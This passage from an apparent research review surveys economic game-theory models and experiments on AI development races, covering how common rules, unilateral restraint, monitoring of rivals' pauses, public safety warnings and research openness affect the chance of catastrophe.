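Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. For three developers bound by a common rule, the answer is 0.25% a month, which is simply the cost of being paid later. A developer choosing alone requires 8.3%, or 33 times as much. In symbols the second figure is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

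Part of the difference is the hazard externality, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others. When one of three developers waits a month, it bears the full loss from its own delay but removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would remove, and its rivals benefit from that reduction without waiting. Waiting must therefore be three times as useful to be worth doing alone, which raises the figure from 0.25% to 0.75%.

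The rest of the incentive to hurry comes from competition for a prize, which is becoming the commercial leader. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times what each developer is worth without it. Under a common rule, all developers finish together and one of them gets the prize whatever the pace, so the group gains nothing from hurrying. But a single developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other raises its chance of the prize from 33% to 55%.

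The calculated results are as follows.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four or five developers racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three developers racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Two developers racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Three developers, prize unaffected by speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
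| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Compute would double more than eleven times in 69 months, so by the end even a research share of 0.06% would exceed all the compute the developers had at the start. The rule that permits only a year's delay achieves much less, and most of the benefit in the bottom row depends on governments or companies sustaining a delay of more than four years relative to the racing pace.

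In this model, devoting more compute to safety without limiting speed has a disappointing effect. If every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, they all take compute away from customers and put the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, whereas the same safety share under a common rule lowers it to 4.1%.

### How much depends on the inputs

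The 18 months and the 75% are scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the racing developers' 50% research share, then calculates how strong the contest between them must be to motivate it. The model therefore does not predict that companies will race at this speed.

Gan also reruns the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The requirement for a lone developer to accept a month's delay drops to 1.7%, about seven times the requirement under the common rule.

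The lower figure also changes which force matters more. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the 75% case, and 69% in the 25% case. These percentages overstate the contest's role because the two forces multiply each other. If a developer counts only a third of the danger, the danger must be three times as large to deter it from pursuing any gain, including the prize. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap in the 75% case and 20% in the 25% case. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65% and 44%, so the externality is the slightly larger cause at the lower level of danger.

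Gan's model stops working if the full-speed danger is below about 12%. Developers would then spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize to win, so competition would not explain their choices. Surveys of AI researchers give median chances of a catastrophe of 5% to 10%. These are not directly comparable with Gan's figure, which assumes a full-speed takeoff, but many people in the field would put the danger near or below 12%. The length of the takeoff matters less. With 36 months instead of 18, the common rule extends the period to 84 months and lowers the danger from 75% to 4%.

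### One developer's restraint against a common rule

If only one of Gan's three developers adopts the 0.06% research share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the careful developer's own models being safer, since the formula gives a 61% chance of catastrophe even if the rivals don't react. But by the same formula, the careful developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty.

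When one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. But it also faces closer competition from the other remaining rivals, which gives it a reason to speed up. If the first developer slows down only slightly, the first effect is stronger only if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times a developer's value without it, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and in Gan's baseline it is exactly three times as large. With four, it must be more than eight times as large, and if it is smaller, one developer's caution causes its rivals to speed up.

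Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about what a single firm can do. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work as well as people, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As an industry splits into more firms, more of its resources go into speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda says they carry on "because other firms are racing" (quoted by UChicago Harris, 2026, the policy school where two of the three work). A catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

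A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −50 to everyone, and the probability of catastrophe is 30% whether one firm races or two. A firm with no rival can then expect 7 minus 15, or −8, from pursuing AGI. If two firms race with even chances of winning, each can expect −11.5, but a firm that quits while its rival continues can expect −15. Each firm therefore does better to keep racing if its rival does, even though both would get 0 if both stopped.

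According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors can be induced to slow down without a law. If one firm convincingly commits itself to moving slowly and investing in safety, its rivals may slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. By the same reasoning, firms also have a selfish motive to ask for regulation, since a limit on every firm removes the pressure to match a reckless rival. The case for restricting compute is more complicated, because when there are few firms, they spend some of any extra resources on safety, which can make AGI safer.

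This conflicts with Gan's result less than it seems to. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one developer makes a large cut, but the effect is small compared with that of a common rule. The papers also differ in what a firm can do when competitive pressure eases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let it move resources from speed to safety. Gan fixes the share of resources spent on safety, so a developer that slows down serves more customers instead, and the only safety gain comes from the passage of time. Both results assume that the firm cannot go back on its commitment. Gan points out that a pledge alone would not hold, because a developer that had slowed to the common rule's pace would always gain by speeding up again.

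The two-team example in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a still more favourable result. If one team publicly commits to total safety before the race, its rival gains an advantage and has less need to cut back on safety, so the rival's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster drops from 50% to 12%, and even the committed team is better off, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25. This result depends on the assumption that the first AI to arrive ends the danger from all the others.

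*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption: each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe happens if the loosest restrictions in the group cross some unknown threshold. A player that is more careful than the rest lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, so in equilibrium all the players choose the same level of restriction. Minimal restriction by everyone is always an equilibrium. A safer level can be an equilibrium only if the player keenest to win would not choose looser restrictions than the others. If the technological advantage is decisive enough, no safer equilibrium exists.

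A public first move can still help in Polborn's model. If players choose in turn rather than all at once, they reach the safest equilibrium available and avoid the reckless outcomes that come only from a failure to coordinate. The first mover's caution helps there only because others follow it.

| | Whose conduct creates the danger | Effect of one developer's binding restraint | Effect of more competitors |
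|---|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | The winner's | Large in the two-team example | More danger in the simplest version |
| **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues** | Firms that put speed before safety | Rivals slow down too | More danger |
| **Gan** | Every developer's, in equal parts | About a quarter of a common rule's benefit | More danger in the cases calculated |
| **Polborn** | The most reckless player's | None unless others follow | Usually less danger, with two rivals the worst case |

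The last column is relevant to proposals to merge AI companies. In Polborn's model, two rivals are more dangerous than many, at least when the prize is small compared with the harm, because a slight advantage seldom decides who wins when there are many competitors. A single developer would be safer than either. Merging five competitors into two could therefore increase the danger, whereas Gan's figures strongly support such a merger.

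Competition can also make firms too slow to release AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes delay release to learn from their rivals' experiments. They find that firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar, as those behind today's leading chatbots broadly are.

### Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma

In most of these models, developers go faster than they would all like. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race without a good reason to, so a race would not show that AI is a prisoner's dilemma or that appeals for restraint are useless. Grace compares developers to rival cities, each trying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't conclude that pulling is wise just because other cities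 are doing it. Yet developers use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on other people and not trying to negotiate.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates how likely loss of control must be for the race to be an assurance game. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the harm from a catastrophe, and *p* the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. If only one side builds it, that side's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This payoff is negative, which makes the game an assurance game, whenever *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

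The essay responds to people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good, so any arms-control agreement would be too easy to break out of. It also quotes a commentator, Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because building the AI and using it are the same act and the loser never gets to retaliate. The essay replies that the harm from losing does not appear in the formula, because a side that trusts its rival to hold back isn't going to lose.

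That is correct about the type of game, but it understates the importance of the fear of losing. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good and has a 20% chance of happening. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 62%. If the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10%, the figure given in the essay as sufficient for an agreement, a side would need to be certain that its rival will hold back. So Aschenbrenner's worry can wreck an agreement even if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

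The 2025 paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues the opposite. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. A larger shared catastrophe widens this region instead of deterring anyone. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to states. If a rival is going ahead anyway, a state faces the catastrophe whether or not it races, and defeat would be an additional loss. This is also Dziuda's explanation, and it is sound for a government that cannot affect what its rival does, even in an assurance game. Grace objects that people assume they cannot influence the rival when they ought to find out whether they can.

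Writers also disagree about what happens if both sides hold back. Abraham and colleagues, who favour the prisoner's dilemma, assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, so careful countries still have to worry about coming second. In the LessWrong essay, nobody builds it if both hold back. An agreement to proceed carefully resembles the first situation, and a moratorium resembles the second. A moratorium could therefore be easier to sustain, although it requires more restraint.

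Developers' willingness to slow down also depends on how bad their leaders think a catastrophe would be for them. Gan's baseline assumes that a developer loses only the company in a catastrophe, so one that is level with its rivals has about as much to lose from a catastrophe as to gain from winning. Executives who also count their own deaths, or everyone's, would slow down sooner than the model predicts. A commenter on the essay counters that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as a way to escape death themselves. Gan replies that few government officials think this way, but concedes that the heads of AI companies might.

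The amount of danger also matters in more elaborate models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms can keep racing when the hazard is low but not when it is high. Grace listed other factors in a 2023 article for TIME, including how much safety a slower pace adds and how much one side's precautions protect everyone. The models of restraint above disagree on these points. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

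The Manhattan Project is one precedent for setting such a threshold during a real race. Polborn recounts that some of its scientists feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop if the probability was above about three in a million. By the essay's formula, that threshold would fit someone who considers the end of the world about 330,000 times as bad as winning the war is good. The calculated probability was slightly below the limit, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A later hydrogen bomb test produced two and a half times the calculated yield. Leaders who would stop AI development at a given level of danger also need a reliable estimate of that danger, and nobody has one.

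## Economic models of what happens when rivals can see each other's work

When an AI developer discloses something publicly, its competitors may learn how advanced it is, whether it has stopped, what dangers it has found in its own models, or how it got its results. Economists have modelled these four kinds of knowledge separately. Their effects on the risk of a disaster differ so much that "transparency" is too broad a term for predicting them.

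### How advanced a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities. In their race model, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety level) wins. In one case, two teams can each have any capability between 0 and 2, and each considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose total safety and there is no risk.

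If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the best safety level for a team with capability *x* is *x*/2. Strong teams remain careful, but a weak team knows it will probably lose unless it cuts corners. Sometimes two weak teams compete and a careless one wins, so the average chance of disaster rises to 33%.

If the teams also learn each other's capabilities, the one that is behind drops all its precautions, since losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader's safety level can then be no higher than its lead. A lead of 1 or more allows total safety, but a lead of 0.1 limits safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. The average chance of disaster over all possible pairs is 42%.

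This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part. A team's odds of winning are *e*^(*m* × lead), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* measures how much a lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20.

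In the main example, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk only when *m* is above about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. Below that, it makes the race safer. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and those who learn they are close gain little by cutting corners when luck may decide the winner. Weak teams that don't know where their rival stands keep taking risks. Even so, a race where no team knows its own capability is always at least as safe as one where each team knows only its own.

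Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's carelessness, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each team is then tempted to leave some of the safety work to the other, and the race becomes more dangerous regardless of what the teams know. This version probably fits AI better, since a company can release a dangerous model without being in the lead.

Applying the result to AI requires knowing how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers are still searching among many different ideas. Frontier models mostly improve on their predecessors, which suggests a decisive race, though an unexpected research idea could still overturn a lead.

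The historical cases give the theory mixed support. Two of them fit the claim that knowing about a rival's progress is dangerous when competitors are close. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead, made its own delayed programme a priority and had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival started a race in response.

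Emery-Xu and colleagues use long-range missiles as their example of rivals who are far apart in capability. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model, because ignorance of the true gap drove the race. But in this case learning the true gap did not slow the race, and the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

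### Whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and studies how much it matters whether each firm can see that the other has stopped.

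In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and ends only when both firms have stopped.

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue only while further progress raises its profits at a higher percentage rate than the rate of catastrophe. If the danger keeps growing, the technology eventually reaches a ceiling where continuing alone isn't worth the risk, even for a firm that is level with its rival. Neither firm goes past this ceiling, because either one can stop there knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

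Even with perfect monitoring, competitors are less careful than a monopolist. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms can go as far as 3.5, where the rate of catastrophe is nearly twice as high.

The firms do worse when each sees the other's actions only after a delay. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

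Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the danger is always above the ceiling, so both firms would like to stop together immediately. If one unit of time is a year, each year of racing carries a 63% chance of catastrophe. Endless racing can still sustain itself if news is delayed by more than 15 years on average. Preventing it requires faster news when the technology is less dangerous, because the firms would be giving up a more valuable race. If the danger is barely high enough for them to want to stop, the limit falls to about 5 years.

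These numbers are illustrative, but such delays do happen. Outsiders took about six years to notice the forbidden emissions of CFC-11 and more than fifteen to learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Shorter delays end the race in this example, but not immediately, because each firm would prefer the other to stop first. Both therefore continue past the ceiling for a while, by a distance roughly proportional to the delay.

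### Why faster news can backfire

So far both firms have been sure that the other would eventually stop. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Two sensible firms can still end the race, either by stopping together on an agreed date or by one stopping first and relying on the other to follow once it finds out.

Faster news about rivals makes it more attractive to stop first, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep. A firm can cheat a little by carrying on past the date until it has proof that its rival has stopped. This wait is long and dangerous when news is slow, but faster news makes it shorter and less dangerous, so each firm is tempted to delay and the agreement fails.

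Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. With the same illustrative numbers, the outcome changes twice as the average delay gets shorter:

| Average delay in learning that a rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| **More than about 2.3 years** | The firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| **Between about 7 months and 2.3 years** | The firms always race forever |
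| **Less than about 7 months** | One firm can safely stop first, and endless racing is no longer certain |

A partial improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none. In the example, though, this happens only if each firm puts the chance of a sensible rival between about 7% and 12%, which is very little trust. When firms trust each other more than that, faster news never removes the possibility of stopping.

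Trust also matters more than how fast news travels. If two sensible firms each give the other an 8% chance of being sensible, they may race forever up to 30% of the time, even when they learn instantly that a rival has stopped. If they put the chance at 50%, that limit is 6% with a delay of 2.3 years and about 0.2% with instant news. Inspections that only report a stop sooner will do little for governments or companies that are convinced their rivals are fanatics. Those rivals need some way to show that they would stop if others did.

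The model's least realistic assumption is that stopping is permanent. A company that pauses training keeps its chips and engineers, and could resume in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem for two countries. In its model, an agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance and the monitoring needed to deter one costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, countries have less time to respond. In an example with a 12-month window for the leading country, voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses would extend it.

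What monitors watch also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, some time after it develops them. Someone who watched only public releases would learn late that a developer had resumed its research, even if they noticed each new product immediately.

### What dangers a rival has found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. Anthropic's announcement warned defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that the company had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

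*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of this double audience. The episode illustrates the model but is not evidence that the effect occurred. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had been running since February, and public records do not show that the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published summaries of the AI model's test scores, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning. The evidence is clearer that news of progress can prompt a response. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

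In the model, a lab finds proof that its system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger, but a competitor also sees it and decides whether to accelerate its own research. The warning confirms the danger, which makes acceleration look riskier. But it also suggests that the lab may be advanced, in which case the competitor has more to gain by catching up.

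Suppose 60% of the labs that find a danger are advanced, and the competitor will accelerate if it thinks the chance that a warning came from an advanced lab is above 40%. If the competitor accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3, because it has a valuable lead, and any other lab loses 1. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and issuing one is worth 2.3 to the lab.

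If the competitor never accelerated, 23% of each kind of lab would issue a warning, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs and the competitor would want to accelerate. If the competitor always accelerated, an advanced lab would lose 3 and gain 2.3 by issuing a warning, so it would keep quiet. Warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, and the competitor would have no reason to accelerate.

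In equilibrium, the competitor accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced lab then expects to gain 0.8 before the cost of preparation and warns 8% of the time, while another lab expects to gain 1.8 and warns 18% of the time. Exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced labs, so the competitor expects to do equally well whether or not it accelerates and has no reason to change its behaviour.

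In general, the competitor accelerates after a fraction *b*/*b*† of warnings, where *b* is the value of warning to the lab and

*b*† = *H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*H* − *L*)/(*q* − *u*).

Here *q* is the 60%, *u* is the 40%, and *H* and *L* are the losses of 3 and 1. These values give *b*† = 4.6, above which the competitor always accelerates. If *q* is no higher than *u*, the competitor never accelerates, so the problem arises only when finding a danger is a strong enough sign of progress.

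Now suppose a government rewards labs for issuing warnings, which raises the value of a warning from 2.3 to 3.45:

| | Warning worth 2.3 | Warning worth 3.45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced labs that warn** | 8% | 12% |
| **Other labs that warn** | 18% | 27% |
| **Competitor's belief that the sender is advanced** | 40% | 40% |
| **Warnings followed by acceleration** | 50% | 75% |

The number of warnings increases by half, but the number of accelerations more than doubles. Somebody who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and what kind of lab sent them would see no change at all. (If competitors differ in how costly they find it to accelerate, their belief rises somewhat with the reward instead of staying at exactly 40%.)

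Voluntary warnings still make everyone safer in this model if labs receive no outside reward for them. A lab then gains from a warning only because an accident would hurt it too. It has to spend money preparing the warning and loses some of its lead if a competitor speeds up, so it will warn only if it expects the defenders' work to prevent more danger than the acceleration creates. Warnings are no longer guaranteed to make everyone safer if publicity or a subsidy gives the lab another reason to speak, or if the lab wants to protect its own customers and ignores the danger that a faster race creates for other people. The OpenAI chief executive's "marketing" remark was, in effect, a claim that Anthropic had an outside reward for speaking.

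In Ding's numerical example, subsidies change the effect of warnings, although the changes in risk are small. Without a subsidy, warnings reduce the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points. The best subsidy nearly doubles that reduction, to 0.039 points, but with a much larger one, warnings increase the chance of an accident by 0.077 points.

A confidential channel to defenders works much better. If labs in the case in the right-hand column of the table can also report privately, and a private report is worth 0.3 less because it reaches fewer defenders, the competitor accelerates after only 10% of public warnings instead of 75%. If it accelerated more often, every advanced lab would switch to the private channel, and the competitor would know that the remaining public warnings came from labs not worth chasing. Advanced labs report about 32% of their dangerous findings publicly or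 privately, up from 12%, and other labs report about 34%, up from 27%.

If a law made labs publish every dangerous finding, 60% of the reports in this example would come from advanced labs, and the competitor would accelerate after every report. The law would still make people safer if defenders could prevent more harm than the acceleration caused. That may be true for software flaws, which defenders can fix, but it is less likely for dangers with no ready defence. Requiring labs to report to defenders or a regulator, without immediate publication, would keep much of the benefit without giving competitors the same signal, as long as nobody leaked the reports.

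Ding assumes that competitors can still catch up. If they couldn't, news of the lab's progress would discourage them instead. As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when capabilities are public, the effect depends on how close the competitors are.

### How a rival achieved its results

Developers could go further and publish the research behind their most capable models. Gan finds that this would slow the race, even though labs could build on each other's work, provided that every lab publishes its findings as soon as it makes them.

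When labs can see each other's work, they all draw on the same knowledge and reach each new level of capability together. No lab can win the prize for commercial leadership by doing more research, because its competitors benefit just as quickly.

Sharing everything also removes the hazard externality. When three labs work separately, a lab that does a little more research gets all of the time it saves but counts only a third of the extra danger. When they share everything, the same research moves the common frontier only a third as far, so it saves only a third as much time. The lab now weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the danger, so it makes the choice that the labs would make as a group. In the baseline calculation, research slows to the pace of the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

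Real releases differ from this ideal in several ways. Companies usually publish late, and even a short delay restores part of their advantage. Under Gan's contest formula, a three-month head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 38.5%. Companies can also keep some research to themselves, which gives them a private incentive to rush again. Releasing open weights gives others a finished model but not necessarily the data and methods that produced it. Foreign competitors can also read whatever domestic companies publish, which Gan's model leaves out.

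Openness is also hard to enforce, because the slower everyone else goes, the more one lab could gain by keeping a discovery secret. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find an unwritten idea. Gan presents the result as a benchmark and does not claim that labs would stay open without enforcement. The model covers only accidents and loss of control, so it leaves out the harm that criminals or hostile states might do with published research.

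Letting auditors monitor safety work does not share any discoveries, so Gan distinguishes it from publishing research. In September 2026, the chip-maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up safety controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit the speed of development or require companies to publish the audit results. In Gan's model, such audits could make each lab's work safer, but every lab would still gain as much as before from going faster.

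Even if publishing everything would help the labs as a group, individual labs may not choose to do it. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models that choice. In the model, a developer that opens its AI gains from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals also gain from studying the release. Each developer cares about its progress relative to its best rival, so it opens its AI only if it gains at least as much as that rival does.

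Suppose the leader's progress stands at 10, the runner-up's at 8 and a third developer's at 4. If the leader opens its model, it gains 1 and the runner-up gains 2, so its lead shrinks from 2 to 1 and it would rather stay closed. If the third developer opens its model, it might gain 1 while the leader, which has less to learn from it, gains only 0.5. That narrows the gap between them from 6 to 5.5. So the least advanced developers have the strongest reason to publish, but Gan's result depends on the leaders publishing too.

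Mladenovic and colleagues also ask when these choices are best for society, but they measure social benefit by total scientific progress and leave out any danger from it. Their model can help explain who will publish and what incentive would change a leader's mind, but not whether publishing would make the world safer.

Partial openness could even be worse than secrecy. If a leader publishes enough for its rival to nearly catch up, but withholds enough that the race is still worth winning, both teams will know that they are close. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, reducing a known lead from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. That calculation leaves out the safety research that teams could share, and it assumes a completely decisive race. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a law requiring half of Gan's ideal would deliver half of the benefit.

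## Experiments in which people race or share a risk

The economic models assume that each competitor works out its best move and makes it. Experimenters can check this by paying people to play a small race, or to guard against a loss that would affect a whole group. The players often depart from the theory.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of strangers recruited online played rival companies. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the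 last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who finished level split the prize.

But playing Unsafe put the winner, and only the winner, at risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that chance.

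Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The table compares the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards, with the predictions of an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the model and provides its predictions.

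| Maximum private risk | Unsafe moves by people | Unsafe moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| **60%** | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| **90%** | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People responded to the danger far less than the model predicts. The 10% group played Unsafe somewhat more than the others. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

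The prediction of 1.9% depends on an odd feature of the game, which is that coming second protects a player from the risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always Unsafe can each expect about 7 units from a nine-round race. A player who opens with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and forgoes the prize, but keeps 16.6 units for certain. In most of the AI race models, coming second offers no such protection, because a catastrophe caused by the winner hurts everyone.

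### How one Unsafe move can spread

If Ruth and Omar play nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60% and both always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 units each. If they had to pick one policy for the whole race, neither would want to switch from Safe, because always choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns an expected 49 units. This is an assurance game, so trusting each other to choose Safe would be enough to keep both careful.

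But Ruth can play Unsafe in the first round only. If Omar stays Safe, Ruth wins by half a step with only a 7% chance of a setback, and can expect 103 units while Omar gets 8.6. But Omar sees her move on the results screen and plays Unsafe in the second round. If Ruth has gone back to Safe by then, they are level again, but she then copies his Unsafe move. They keep alternating, so her one early move leads to nine Unsafe moves out of eighteen. If Ruth instead plays Unsafe again in the second round, both are Unsafe at once, and if they keep copying each other they stay Unsafe to the end. Ruth can then expect 47 units and Omar 17, so even Ruth does worse than if both had stayed Safe.

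Real players copied each other less mechanically. Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice, to find what predicted each Unsafe move. These analyses were exploratory, done after the researchers' registered predictions had failed. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. The type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. With it, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057), so part of the apparent copying may just be a difference between pairs.

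An Unsafe choice in the first round was also associated with more Unsafe choices later, although the coefficient (0.217) is not statistically significant in the fullest analysis.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). But if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same analysis implies that being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler analysis that ignores these combinations of choices, race position had no clear effect.

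The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, because everybody in it had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, for example through transparency, monitoring or credible commitments. Their players already had a lot of transparency. They could see their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, and more than half of their moves were still Unsafe. They could not talk, sign an agreement or fine each other. The paper leaves commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments, so it offers no direct evidence on how people in an AI race would respond to any of them.

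### When everyone shares the loss

Climate researchers have studied losses that fall on careful and careless people alike, which the race game leaves out. The standard game comes from a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability they know from the start.

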